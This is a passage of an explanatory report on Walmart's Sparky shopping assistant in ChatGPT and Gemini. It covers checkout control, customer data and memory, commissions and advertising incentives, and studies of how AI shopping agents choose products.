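| Membership benefits | Available | Confirmed at launch by OpenAI | Planned |
| Shared cart | Available | Reported at launch by Albu | Planned |
| Suggestions based on past purchases | Available | Described by Danker before launch | Planned |
| Finishing an order later in Walmart's app | Available | Described by Danker before launch | Described by Danker as a plan |
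| Cart from a photographed list | Available in the United States | No confirmation found | No confirmation found |
| Help from a photo of a stain | Available in the United States | No confirmation found | No confirmation found |
| Recipes with ingredients added to the cart | Available in the United States | No confirmation found | No confirmation found |
| Flashing shelf labels | Available in the United States | No confirmation found | No confirmation found |

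In its holiday announcement, partly reprinted in *Walmart’s Sparky AI Shopping Agent Makes Holiday Magic Real* (Ohlemeier, 2026), Walmart offers Sparky's help "in the app, online and in stores". That description doesn't mention ChatGPT or Gemini, but some of the new functions may have reached ChatGPT, since Walmart can update its server without changing the chatbot.

A ChatGPT user might also get a similar result without Sparky's photo function. ChatGPT can read images, and OpenAI lets apps receive uploaded files, so ChatGPT could turn a photographed list into text and search for each item through Walmart's app. The shopper would still have to log in to have "bin bags" matched to the brand the family usually buys, because that information is in Walmart's records.

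## What does Walmart control, and what does the chatbot still control?

Replacing native checkout gave Walmart back control of the later stages of a sale, but OpenAI still controls the earlier ones, including whether the shopper sees a Walmart product.

| Stage of the sale | Click-out | Native checkout | Sparky embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | ChatGPT answers | ChatGPT answers | ChatGPT answers |
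| Choice of retailer | ChatGPT ranks the shops, and the shopper picks one | ChatGPT ranks the shops, and the shopper picks one | ChatGPT ranks the shops, and the shopper picks one |
| Choice and order of products | ChatGPT before the tap, Walmart's website after it | ChatGPT throughout | ChatGPT before the tap, Sparky after it |
| Identity and history | Walmart, once she logs in on its website | ChatGPT; Walmart gets the details of the order | Walmart has her purchases, ChatGPT her conversations |
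| Payment | Walmart | She pays on OpenAI's screen, and Walmart processes the payment | Walmart |
| Service after the sale | Walmart | Walmart | Walmart |

Even with Instant Checkout, merchants remained responsible for processing payments, TechInformed reported. When shoppers order through a link, OpenAI's support staff cannot manage the merchant's order reports or policies, according to OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*.

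The click-out and Sparky columns are almost identical, so Walmart could have regained the same control in March 2026 by going back to links. With Sparky, shoppers don't have to leave for another website, but it runs in a window inside OpenAI's product, under OpenAI's rules.

A shopper who asks for Walmart by name chooses the retailer herself instead of leaving the choice to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* explains that an app she has connected can also start during later conversations. But Danker's GLP-1 shopper hadn't mentioned a store or even a product.

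### Walmart's case

Investors' main worry was disintermediation, that a chatbot would come between Walmart and its customers. Analysts raised it with Danker twice in early 2026. In the January interview that Walmart transcribed, Joseph Teklits of the advisory firm ICR described a customer who used to visit Walmart's website but now goes to Gemini, so Walmart loses "a transaction here and there". In March, Gutman asked whether shopping through ChatGPT was disintermediation by definition. "I would argue it's intermediation," Danker replied, according to Walmart. After Gutman repeated the word, Danker described it as "more unified" instead.

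His argument was better than his wording. He said in January that with Sparky embedded, Walmart no longer receives only orders but also "customers who are in the midst of placing an order". Under native checkout, Walmart learned about the GLP-1 shopper only after she had bought one tub of protein powder, and all it could do was send it. With Sparky, Walmart can offer her a different powder or a shaker bottle while she is still deciding.

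Sparky controls which items to show and in what order. That control would be valuable to any shop, because people can only buy what they notice. It also lets Walmart keep selling advertising.

Danker also argued that the chatbots bring Walmart business it would otherwise miss, from people who wanted advice and hadn't planned to buy anything. Supplements sold best in the pilot, which gives his argument some support because it makes it less likely that shoppers were moving their weekly grocery shopping to ChatGPT. But the same people might have bought the supplements from Walmart anyway.

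Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision* viewed the January interview favourably, suggesting that Walmart could be co-opting the AI platforms rather than being disrupted by them. But it also described Walmart as positioning itself to fulfil purchases that begin with AI. That is close to what the analysts feared, because a company that mainly delivers what another company's software recommends can have little say over what people buy, even if it handles many orders.

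### The choices ChatGPT makes before the tap

ChatGPT could have recommended eggs and lentils to the GLP-1 shopper, or a powder from Target. Once Sparky opens, it can influence which brand she buys, but it can't reach shoppers ChatGPT has sent elsewhere.

Danker did not dispute this. He said in January that the chatbots "of course" have an algorithm that picks the products, and in March that they choose among many retailers. He argued that they would choose Walmart on its merits, because it has an enormous range, is known for low prices, delivers quickly, and is trusted to send the right item and take it back if something is wrong. In his view, chatbots have good reason to show Walmart because dissatisfied users will stop coming back. He added that Walmart already appeared in ChatGPT "quite a lot", but gave no figure.

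OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* supports part of this. ChatGPT first looks for products that suit the request, using information such as prices, descriptions, reviews and its memory of the user. When the shopper selects a product, ChatGPT may then list merchants that sell it, ranked on factors like availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller.

Walmart's range and prices should help it in that ranking. OpenAI does not mention delivery speed or trust, but the factors it lists are only examples, and "quality" might cover both. The preference for makers and primary sellers could hurt Walmart, because a supplement brand with its own online shop might rank above Walmart for the same product.

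Profound's *ChatGPT shopping end to end breakdown* also found that ChatGPT showed only about four products each time, based on 201,137 runs of shopping prompts from one week in June 2026. About 87% of these product cards came from web pages that ChatGPT's systems had collected, and 13% from data that merchants had sent directly. Profound sells services to brands that want to appear in AI answers, so it benefits if this looks like a problem that needs expert help. If its figures are right, a retailer that sends OpenAI a perfect product list still has limited influence over what shoppers see, though some of the web pages ChatGPT collects will be the retailer's own.

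Danker's argument about incentives works best when Walmart's offer is clearly better. Suppose, using invented prices, that a tub of powder costs $25 at Walmart and $40 everywhere else. If ChatGPT left Walmart out, some users would find the cheaper tub themselves and trust ChatGPT less. But if Target sold the tub for $25.50 and delivered it just as fast, ChatGPT could list Target first and Walmart would lose the sale. Hardly anyone would mind paying the extra 50 cents, and the shopper would probably never find out.

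ChatGPT may put a "Best price" label on the lowest price it knows of, which gives the cheapest seller some protection. But the shopper has to look past the first price she sees to find the label. That first price usually comes from the first merchant on the list, which OpenAI warns may not be the cheapest.

### What would stop OpenAI from changing the rules?

No public commitment would stop OpenAI from changing how ChatGPT ranks merchants. OpenAI expects these rankings to change, for instance by taking more account of each user's preferences, and it has already withdrawn one assurance that mattered to retailers. On 31 October 2026, an OpenAI page still told shoppers that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that they were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". By 5 December, OpenAI had replaced that sentence with a statement that product results were not ads and a reference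 to its description of how ChatGPT selects them.

The deleted sentence had ruled out the possibility that Walmart or a rival could get better placement through a deal with OpenAI. As of December, OpenAI's shopping page no longer ruled this out. The deletion doesn't prove that partnerships now affect the results. OpenAI was rewriting its shopping pages around the launch of a new payment service and may have just wanted a shorter introduction.

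Who handles payment has changed too. OpenAI handed checkout back to merchants in March, but on 13 November its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for the company's AI agents to pay on users' behalf. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payment products, told CNBC that when people found something they were excited to buy, the company wanted to "get them through to that endpoint", as quoted in Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

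The wallet is not an immediate threat to Sparky. It opened only to US users on ChatGPT's Pro plan, and OpenAI designed it to work with businesses' existing payment systems. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has asked Walmart to use it inside Sparky's window. Still, by November it was clear that the March announcement was not a lasting promise that OpenAI would stay out of payment.

OpenAI also sets the criteria that apps must meet to be available in ChatGPT, according to its *Introducing apps in ChatGPT*, and runs the directory where people find them. It could tighten its rules on what an app may display, or feature a Walmart competitor's app more prominently.

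Walmart has some protection. Most of its online customers still start shopping in its app, where OpenAI has no control. Walmart can also offer Sparky to competing chatbots, and it says that since October it has published terms for outside AI agents to use its shop. Its contract with OpenAI may also contain guarantees, but neither company has published it.

These protections would discourage OpenAI from shutting Walmart out. A chatbot that couldn't find anything at the largest American retailer would look broken, and people would notice within days. The protections are much weaker against small changes. If Walmart slipped from first to third place for protein powder, its sales would fall, but it could struggle to tell whether OpenAI had changed the ranking or a competitor had cut its price. Danker's reply therefore applies to whether Walmart appears in ChatGPT, but much less to how prominently.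 The problem would grow if people did more of their shopping through ChatGPT, because Walmart's best defence is that most of its customers don't need a chatbot to reach it.

### What Walmart shares about its customers

In January, Teklits asked Danker whether Walmart would share its customer data with the chatbots. Danker said that what Walmart learns through its own products and stores "stays within Walmart" and that it does not share this with OpenAI or Google. He made an exception for "small bits of data" needed to complete a transaction, such as the information Gemini needs to show a customer that her order is on its way. He said customers would have to agree explicitly before Walmart shared even that.

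Walmart's privacy terms neither confirm nor contradict this. Walmart (2026) updated its privacy notice on 31 March, a week after Sparky's launch in ChatGPT. The fuller July text of the *Walmart Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the kinds of companies that receive customer data, including delivery firms, payment processors, advertisers and social media platforms, but does not name OpenAI or mention outside chatbots.

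The notice also offers a weaker guarantee of consent than Danker's promise. For any disclosure the notice doesn't describe, Walmart promises "specific notice" or a request for consent, as the law requires. Specific notice could be a message telling the shopper what Walmart is about to share, without asking her to agree. Danker's promise may still accurately describe how Sparky works in a chatbot.

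Customer data does leave Walmart in other ways. Under the notice, Walmart shares personal information with publishers and social media platforms so they can show its customers ads. Walmart also acknowledges that it has disclosed every category of personal information it collects to other companies, including those in its own corporate group, for business purposes. Danker's statement makes sense only as a claim about the chatbot partnerships, because it is not true of Walmart's customer data in general.

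Walmart also collects what shoppers write to its own AI assistants, and can use personal information to train its AI and target advertising. In August 2026, it updated the *Walmart Privacy Notice* to say that it receives written transcripts when people speak to Sparky on its websites and apps, but does not analyse their voices to identify them.

### What ChatGPT can see and remember

Sparky's window exchanges information with ChatGPT, and Walmart largely controls how much of it reaches ChatGPT's model. When a shopper instead follows an ordinary link to Walmart's website, OpenAI doesn't need to receive anything about what she does there.

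Any information that reaches the model can remain in use after the purchase. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use information from an app to answer questions. If the user has turned on Memory, which carries facts about them from one conversation to the next, ChatGPT can also use that information to create new memories. OpenAI blocks new memories for some apps and sensitive sources, but doesn't specify whether Walmart's app is one of them. For people on personal plans, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" controls whether OpenAI can train its models on eligible conversations, with further limits for some apps.

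Even a small piece of data can therefore be useful to ChatGPT. For example, Walmart might send ChatGPT only a notice that the GLP-1 shopper's protein powder has shipped. That notice is evidence that ChatGPT's recommendation led to a sale. If ChatGPT stores this as a memory, it could use it the next time she asks about food or supplements. It might suggest Walmart again because she was happy to buy there, or a cheaper powder from another shop just as her tub runs out. ChatGPT would have the information most useful for its next recommendation, even though Walmart had not shared her full purchase history.

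A shopper can disconnect the Walmart app to stop future access, but she has to delete her old chats and ChatGPT's memories separately. According to OpenAI, Walmart's privacy policy covers any data Walmart has already received.

Data can also flow from ChatGPT to Walmart, which Danker's answer did not cover. OpenAI may send an app the relevant parts of a conversation and, where permitted, existing memories. The app may also receive the user's IP address, device details and approximate location. OpenAI tells app makers to collect only the minimum they need, and ChatGPT asks users to agree when they first connect an app.

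Other shopping features in ChatGPT have stricter rules. For shopping research, a tool that compares products across the web, OpenAI's *ChatGPT shopping research* states: "Your chats are never shared with retailers." If someone researches protein powders with that tool and then opens Walmart's app, relevant parts of her conversation may go to Walmart.

Walmart's notice allows it to draw inferences from sensitive personal information and use them to promote products, with the customer's consent where the law requires it. If Walmart's app does receive details such as her GLP-1 drug, one question about a new medicine could affect which products Walmart advertises to her for months.

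The division of control is even less clear in Gemini. Danker said that Google, like OpenAI, would personalise its suggestions using people's activity in its own products, and that Walmart would not add its customer records. No Google terms for the Walmart service have surfaced, so his is the only available account of what the two companies planned to exchange. It does not establish whether Gemini could remember an order after announcing that it was on its way.

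## Who earns what from the sale, and does that affect what shoppers see?

OpenAI charged merchants a commission on sales through Instant Checkout. Neither OpenAI nor Google has said whether it earns anything when Sparky completes a sale. Walmart keeps the profit on the goods and can charge brands for a prominent place in its shop. This gives Walmart a reason to have Sparky recommend the product that earns it the most, even when another would suit the shopper better.

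### OpenAI's commission

*Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement for Instant Checkout, mentioned only "a small fee" that merchants would pay on completed purchases. Kahn saw the feature as a way to earn money from ChatGPT's users, many of whom paid nothing.

In early 2026 it became public that OpenAI charged Shopify merchants 4% of each ChatGPT purchase, a rate OpenAI confirmed to Forrester. According to Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*, these merchants also had to use Shopify's payment service, which commonly charges 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a $40 order, that comes to $1.60 for OpenAI and $1.46 for payment, or almost 8% in total. Forrester estimated that this was about half of Amazon's cut. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot charged no such fee at the time, according to Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026).

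Forrester could not establish whether merchants outside Shopify would pay the same, and Walmart has never published its rate. A company as large as Walmart could probably negotiate a lower one, but even a small commission matters to a retailer with thin profits. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, Walmart had operating income of $7.8 billion on revenue of $188.8 billion, according to International Business Times' *Walmart's Sales Hit $188.8 Billion* (2026). Operating income is the money left after paying for goods, staff and other running costs. Walmart kept about 4.1 cents per dollar of revenue, so a 4% commission would take nearly all the profit on an average sale.

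The comparison is rough, because one more online order doesn't add a full share of the cost of running stores. Still, it suggests that Walmart had a financial reason to leave native checkout even if the feature had sold as well as links did. Danker did not mention cost when he announced the change.

OpenAI said the fee didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, "to optimize the user experience" (OpenAI). A merchant that had agreed to pay the commission could therefore rank above one that hadn't. OpenAI's reason is plausible, since buying in the chat took fewer steps, but the rule also steered shoppers towards sales that earned OpenAI money.

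### Do the chatbots earn anything from Sparky's sales?

In January 2026, Teklits asked Danker whether Walmart was sharing revenue with the chatbots and whether that threatened its profit margin. Danker replied that working with them "isn't actually fundamentally different from a search ad" (Walmart). Retailers pay for search ads, so he may have expected Walmart to pay the chatbots in some form, but he gave no terms. He said Walmart would judge the arrangement the way it had judged search advertising, by whether it reached people who would not otherwise have thought of shopping there.

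When OpenAI began moving purchases into merchants' own apps, The Decoder concluded that some or all of the expected commission money would go to those merchants instead. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI could still earn a commission even though Walmart controls the payment. Websites that refer shoppers to a retailer often earn a share of the resulting sales, which the retailer calculates from its own records. Walmart could pay OpenAI the same way, or it could pay a flat fee or nothing.

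Even less is known about Google's terms with Walmart. Retail Brew reported that Gemini was free "for now", but that applied to Shopify merchants in January, before Sparky's planned launch on Gemini. The report shows that Google was willing to forgo a fee to attract sellers, but not what it agreed with Walmart.

### Walmart's advertising business

Walmart earns much of its profit from sources other than selling goods. One is retail media, the advertising it sells to brands on its shopping pages and tools. For instance, a maker of protein powder can pay to appear near the top when someone searches Walmart's app for "protein".

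Walmart's global advertising business brought in about $6.4 billion in its last fiscal year, according to an estimate by the marketing research company WARC in Borrelli (2026), *Walmart's shopper base is shifting*. That is less than a tenth of Amazon's roughly $68 billion in advertising revenue, and under 1% of Walmart's total revenue. But selling an ad costs far less than buying, storing and delivering a tub of powder. Advertising and membership fees together made up about a third of Walmart's operating income, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Rolls Out Agentic Advertiser Assistant* (2026).

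Advertising is hard to separate from the rest of Walmart's profit. Depending on the deal, Walmart records ad income either as sales or as a reduction in the cost of the goods it sells (Walmart, 2024).

In the quarter reported in November 2026, Walmart's advertising revenue rose 25% worldwide and 37% in the United States, and its membership fee income rose 17%, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart reports $188.8 billion revenue in third quarter* (2026). Total revenue rose 5.2%. A year earlier, Walmart (2025) reported that advertising revenue had grown 53% worldwide, including the television maker VIZIO, and 33% at Walmart Connect, its American advertising division.

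Instant Checkout supported neither advertising nor membership income. ChatGPT chose the products throughout, so Walmart had no placements to sell to brands. Members who bought there got none of the benefits they paid for.

### Ads inside Sparky

Walmart tested advertising in Sparky from September to early November 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in RetailWire's *Will Ads Be Disruptive or Beneficial to Conversational Commerce?* (2025). One format was the "sponsored prompt", a suggested question that a brand pays for. When a shopper taps it, Sparky answers and shows an ad through which she can buy the product, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Considers Ads in Chatbot*. Amazon had recently introduced the same format in its assistant, Rufus.

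Brands use ordinary search ads to compete for the attention of shoppers who have already typed what they want. A sponsored prompt also lets a brand influence what shoppers ask. A hypothetical protein powder brand might sponsor the question "How much protein do I need each day?"

In early December 2025, Walmart was considering what to do next with the ads, RetailWire reported. EMARKETER's *Walmart bets on agentic AI with advertising assistant, Sparky ads* reports that Khurrum Malik of Walmart Connect still considered it "early days" for shopping assistants. Brands were hesitant to hand control to AI agents, but the sponsored prompts intrigued commerce executives, according to Digiday's *Walmart Connect takes a play out of the Amazon playbook*. Two ad agency executives told Digiday they were already testing Walmart's AI tools. In January 2026, Walmart Connect said it would keep testing formats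 in Sparky (PYMNTS).

A sponsored prompt is a separate item on the screen, but the products Sparky itself recommends are harder to judge. In the stained sweater example, they appear under the heading "Sparky's Picks", and when a shopping list includes only "paper plates", Sparky chooses which brand goes in the cart. Rijo reported that, as of 31 October 2026, Walmart had not said whether any of these picks were paid ads.

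### Do the ads follow Sparky into ChatGPT?

Gutman asked Danker about this in March because investors could see how Walmart might win sales through chatbots but not what would happen to its advertising. "Fundamentally, we get paid when we generate sales," Danker said, although Walmart also sells some display advertising. Walmart generates those sales by choosing which products people see and in what order. Sparky makes the same choices in ChatGPT as in Walmart's app, so he thinks the service brands pay for "travels neatly" from one to the other (Walmart).

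He added that the chatbots could even increase advertising income, by giving brands a chance to reach people who hadn't planned to shop.

Walmart could sell ads in Sparky's ChatGPT window, but no evidence has surfaced that it does. OpenAI would also have to allow the ads, since it sets the rules for apps. Three weeks before the public launch, Gutman asked Danker directly whether Walmart would keep the advertising money, and Danker talked instead about choosing items and building a full basket. Walmart hasn't disclosed whether payments from brands affect how Sparky ranks products in Walmart's own app, so they might already affect rankings in ChatGPT without anyone outside the companies knowing.

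OpenAI also sells its own advertising in ChatGPT. Less than 200 days after launch, that business was earning $1 billion a year on an annualized basis from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). These rates project revenue from a short period over a full year, and a shopping holiday is an unusually strong period. Even the pre-holiday rate of $2 billion is almost a third of what Walmart's advertising business earned in its last fiscal year.

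A brand can pay OpenAI to show an ad during a ChatGPT conversation. If Walmart also sold ad placements in Sparky, the same brand might pay again to appear near the top when the shopper taps through to it. The two audiences may have overlapped little at first, because OpenAI's ads help pay for the free version of ChatGPT, while Sparky reportedly opened to paying subscribers first.

### One order under each arrangement

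Suppose the shopper with the GLP-1 prescription buys a $40 tub of protein powder that cost Walmart $30. All the numbers are invented except the 4% commission, which is the rate for Shopify merchants. Under native checkout she buys only the powder. With Sparky she may also accept a suggested $10 shaker bottle, which cost Walmart $6 and whose maker pays Walmart $1 for each sale from the ad. The example assumes that Walmart can sell such an ad in ChatGPT and that OpenAI takes no commission on Sparky's sales.

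| Invented example | Native checkout | Sparky, powder only | Sparky, powder and advertised bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper pays | $40.00 | $40.00 | $50.00 |
| Walmart's margin on the goods | $10.00 | $10.00 | $14.00 |
| Commission to OpenAI | $1.60 | $0 | $0 |
| Ad money to Walmart | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Left for Walmart before delivery and other costs | $8.40 | $10.00 | $15.00 |

Walmart is $6.60 better off in the last column than under native checkout. Of that, $4 is the margin on the bottle, $1.60 comes from avoiding the commission, and $1 comes from the ad. If OpenAI charged 4% on Sparky's sales, it would receive $2 from the larger order and Walmart would still have $13.

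Delivery would widen the gap, because the powder can ship with the detergent already in her cart instead of in its own box. But Walmart gains much less if she ignores the bottle, so its gain depends on how often people accept Sparky's suggestions.

OpenAI loses its $1.60 in both Sparky columns, but it could make up part of the loss through advertising. If the powder's maker paid OpenAI 50 cents for an ad in the conversation, OpenAI would keep that money whichever checkout the shopper used, even if she bought nothing.

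Membership fees don't appear in the table because members pay them for a period rather than per order. They still affect Walmart's interests, because a member who gets her usual benefits inside ChatGPT has one more reason to renew.

### A general adviser hands over to a shop

The shopper goes with one tap from ChatGPT, which can recommend products from many retailers or recommend nothing, to Sparky, which offers only what Walmart sells. Rijo draws the same contrast with Google's image search, where a photo of a stain can lead to any retailer.

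Shoppers in a Walmart store know the staff won't send them to Target for a cheaper tub of powder. In ChatGPT, the shopper stays in the same window where she may have just received sensible advice about her medicine, so she could easily trust Sparky's suggestions as part of that advice. She can still ask ChatGPT whether another shop sells the powder for less, but she has to think of asking, and Walmart would gain nothing by reminding her.

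Danker argues that Walmart's interests match the shopper's. If Sparky showed products merely because someone had paid for them, he said, people wouldn't buy them, and the ad would fail the customer, the advertiser and Walmart. This is convincing for products that don't fit the request. Someone looking for protein powder won't buy a garden hose because its maker bought an ad, so showing it would waste Walmart's best position.

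The defence fails when two products both suit the shopper and one earns Walmart more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that powders A and B each bring a margin of $10, and that B's maker also pays Walmart $2 per sale. Each shopper either buys the first powder she sees or buys no powder.

- If Sparky puts A first for 1,000 shoppers and 50 buy it, Walmart earns $500.
- If Sparky puts B first and 50 buy it, Walmart earns $600.
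- If B appeals to fewer people and only 42 buy it, Walmart still earns $504.

B can therefore lose about one buyer in six and remain the more profitable choice. A bad recommendation would eventually lose too many sales to be worthwhile, but a slightly worse one could still be more profitable. Sales figures also don't show what shoppers missed. If B cost $3 more than A and was no better, everyone who bought it would have overpaid, but Walmart would still count the ad as a success.

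Walmart has a longer-term reason for restraint, because most of its online orders come from members who shop there repeatedly. In January, Danker called trust and affordability the most important currency in this kind of shopping. Walmart's need to keep that trust should protect shoppers best on products they buy often and can judge for value. A household that buys milk every week will notice a worse brand or a higher price. Shoppers are less able to judge supplements, the pilot's best sellers, because few could tell after a month whether a different vitamin would have served them better.

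Shops have long had this conflict, because they sell prominent shelf positions and sponsored search results. The difference here is how many alternatives the shopper sees. Danker said in January that Walmart's app would show people the tomato paste it predicts they want instead of eight different ones. That saves shoppers time if the choice is honest, but it also makes the single place worth more to a brand and leaves shoppers with nothing to compare the product to.

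Gutman suggested that advertising might disappear if software did the shopping and no person was looking. Danker disagreed, saying that something would still have to decide which items come first, and that this decision "still factors the advertisers' needs in, in exactly the same way" (Walmart). He also argued that people will use such agents only if the agents choose roughly as they would themselves. Both can be true when two products are nearly identical, and the advertiser's money could then decide the purchase without the shopper ever seeing an ad.

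Clear labels would help while people still look at the screen. If Sparky marked B as sponsored, the shopper could trust the recommendation less or scroll on to A.

### How AI agents choose products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had AI models pick products from its pages. They randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings, reviews and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

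A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the models chose it. All the models favoured the top row, but they differed on columns, so no single spot was best for every model. A "sponsored" label made them less likely to choose a product, and an endorsement from the shop made them more likely to. Like people, they generally favoured lower prices and better ratings, though these affected some models' choices far more than others'. Small changes to a product's description, aimed at the AI buyer, could also win it a substantial share of sales.

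Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found an even stronger effect of order in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where customers' AI agents dealt with businesses' AI agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

Neither experiment tested Sparky, and newer models may behave differently. Both also studied agents that buy for a customer, whereas Sparky works for the shop. Their results apply most directly to ChatGPT's model, if Walmart sends it a list of products to narrow down before the window opens. The order of that list could then affect which powder the shopper sees. And if the model is less likely to pick products labelled "sponsored" but more likely to pick those a shop endorses, a brand would get more for its money from an unlabelled place among Sparky's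 picks than from a labelled ad.

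## How did OpenAI and Google respond?

OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout from all its merchants, not just Walmart, in March 2026, and by November it was offering a different way to pay. Google changed less; since January, its UCP standard had let retailers sell through either Google's checkout or their own.

### OpenAI's retreat

OpenAI quietly removed Instant Checkout for Shopify merchants and other retailers on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. On the same day, Danker told investors that shoppers could still see Walmart's version but that it would disappear within a month. OpenAI had probably decided to remove the feature by then but not yet switched it off for Walmart.

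Forrester noted that OpenAI's first statement, to The Information, included the words "temporary" and "scale back". On 11 March, a spokesperson said that moving sales into retailers' own ChatGPT apps would give merchants more control, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*. On 24 March, OpenAI wrote that the "initial version" of Instant Checkout had been less flexible than the company wanted. OpenAI did not rule out another attempt at payments in any of these statements.

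Most merchants went back to their own checkouts. When a shopper picks a Shopify merchant's product, ChatGPT's phone app opens the merchant's shop in a built-in browser, and the web version opens it in a new tab, Mishra reported. Shopify already supplied the product data, so its merchants had no extra work. Millions of them could now appear in ChatGPT, instead of a few dozen, because OpenAI required much less of them.

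ChatGPT apps were for merchants that wanted more than a link. OpenAI had offered tools for building them since October 2025, before Walmart's pilot began. PYMNTS, summarising The Information, reported that about 100 companies had apps by 11 March, but only Instacart let people pay inside one. It also said apps might struggle because people may think of ChatGPT as a place for research, may not know the apps exist, or may follow a link to the shop instead. Lack of awareness should be less of a problem for Walmart's app, because it opens when the shopper taps a Walmart product.

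OpenAI also extended ACP beyond orders and payments to include product data, which merchants could send directly or through companies such as Salesforce and Stripe. OpenAI planned to add local availability and delivery times. That could help Walmart, since ChatGPT could then recommend a shop that can fit tyres today over one that needs a week.

### Did Walmart push OpenAI out of checkout?

Walmart's poor results may have led OpenAI to drop the feature, or OpenAI may have been dropping it anyway. The dates fit the second explanation better, though Walmart probably contributed.

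WIRED reported the threefold gap in conversion rates on 18 March, two weeks after OpenAI began to withdraw, so the resulting bad publicity can't have caused the decision. But OpenAI could have seen the weak sales much earlier, because the purchases ran through its own software.

OpenAI also had problems unrelated to Walmart. Hardly any Shopify merchants had joined, Etsy's sales were low, and OpenAI had no system for collecting sales tax. If Walmart had been the only unhappy partner, OpenAI could have let it leave and kept the feature for everyone else.

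Danker's remarks show that Walmart expected the change. On 4 March he called Instant Checkout "a very temporary moment in time", as Mishra reported, and he already knew roughly when it would end. Building the replacement must have taken more than a few days, so the two companies had probably agreed on it some time before. Walmart's January plan for Gemini also came well before news of OpenAI's retreat.

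This doesn't prove that Walmart forced OpenAI to make the change. Danker had good reason to present it to investors as Walmart's own plan, and in OpenAI's announcement he said only that the companies had "been able to learn together". Most likely, both companies had lost faith in the feature by early 2026, and Walmart's results added to OpenAI's other reasons for dropping it. No public evidence shows which company proposed the change first.

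### Google's two routes

Google started with native checkout. Pichai (2026), in *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail*, gave the example of a shopper looking for a Monos suitcase. She would tap a "Buy" button in Gemini, or in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, and pay with Google Pay. Monos could offer her a new-member price or suggest packing cubes before she paid.

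The service Walmart announced the same day, 11 January, instead used Walmart's own checkout, according to Customer Experience Dive (2026).

One standard can support both routes because retailers choose which parts of it to use. Each retailer publishes a list of the functions its systems support, such as product search, a cart, checkout or account linking. The chatbot has a list too, and the two sides use only the functions they share (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*).

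In Google's demonstration of native checkout, an AI agent orders a $35 bouquet from a flower shop without needing to open the shop's website. The shop's server opens an order, the agent adds a discount code worth $3.50, and the server returns a total of $31.50. A retailer that wants shoppers to see its own checkout can instead use UCP's embedded option, which places that checkout inside the chatbot. The embedded option closely matches what Walmart planned, although Walmart's announcement did not go into such detail.

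Rijo also writes that Walmart and Target switched on checkout inside Gemini on 11 January. That is probably a mistake, because Walmart wrote that day that it had "plans to launch" its service, and Pichai said the "Buy" button was coming "soon".

### Why Google kept both

Suresh Ganapathy, who leads Google's consumer shopping products, called the company "a matchmaker, not a marketplace" in Modern Retail's *Google’s Universal Cart will soon be available to Walmart, Target shoppers* (2026). The retailer remains the legal seller, and Ganapathy said Google had no plans to take a cut of purchases.

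Google can be relaxed about who runs the checkout because it sells advertising. According to Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), brands that use UCP would soon be able to let people buy directly from shopping ads on YouTube. If more people buy after seeing an ad, brands will pay more for it, even if Google earns nothing from the sale. OpenAI had planned to take a commission on each order, which was easiest to collect through its own checkout.

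Google still had reasons to offer native checkout. It tells merchants that shoppers may abandon fewer carts if they can use the card and address already saved with Google. Some shops also have no assistant of their own and would gain little from a custom-built service.

Keeping the retailer-built route probably helped Google sign up large companies. In an example Rijo takes from Google's engineers, fifty chatbots and fifty retailers would need 2,500 separate connections without a common standard. A standard saves that work only if important retailers adopt it, and Walmart might have refused one that required it to give up its checkout. Adoption was still slow. According to Rijo's explainer, last updated in September 2026, only 26 sites used UCP.

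Google's design was already public in January, so it can't have been a response to OpenAI's retreat in March. Google may have learned from earlier complaints about Instant Checkout, but it has not said so.

### Which retailers took which route?

Several retailers tried different arrangements with different chatbots, or more than one with the same company, so retailers were not clearly split into supporters and opponents of native checkout.

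| Retailer | In ChatGPT | With Google |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Sparky, in its own app | Sparky planned for Gemini; also in Universal Cart |
| Gap | No arrangement reported | Native checkout in Gemini and AI search, announced in March |
| Sephora | Own app announced in March, with checkout to follow; product data through ACP | Universal Cart |
| Target | Own app; product data through ACP | Helped develop UCP; Universal Cart |
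| Etsy | Working on an app in March | Helped develop UCP |
| Instacart | Own app with checkout inside | Connected to Google's Gemini Spark agent in July |
| Shopify's merchants | Checkout on the merchant's website | Some in Universal Cart |

Axios called Gap's decision an early test of whether people will buy inside a chat, but reported no reason from Gap. The others mostly wanted to control what shoppers see. Mishra reported that an Etsy spokesperson said an app would give the company more say over how shopping looks and feels in ChatGPT, though Etsy had not settled on an app as its long-term approach. OpenAI quoted Shopify's Mani Fazeli praising the new browser window for keeping the merchant's brand "front and center".

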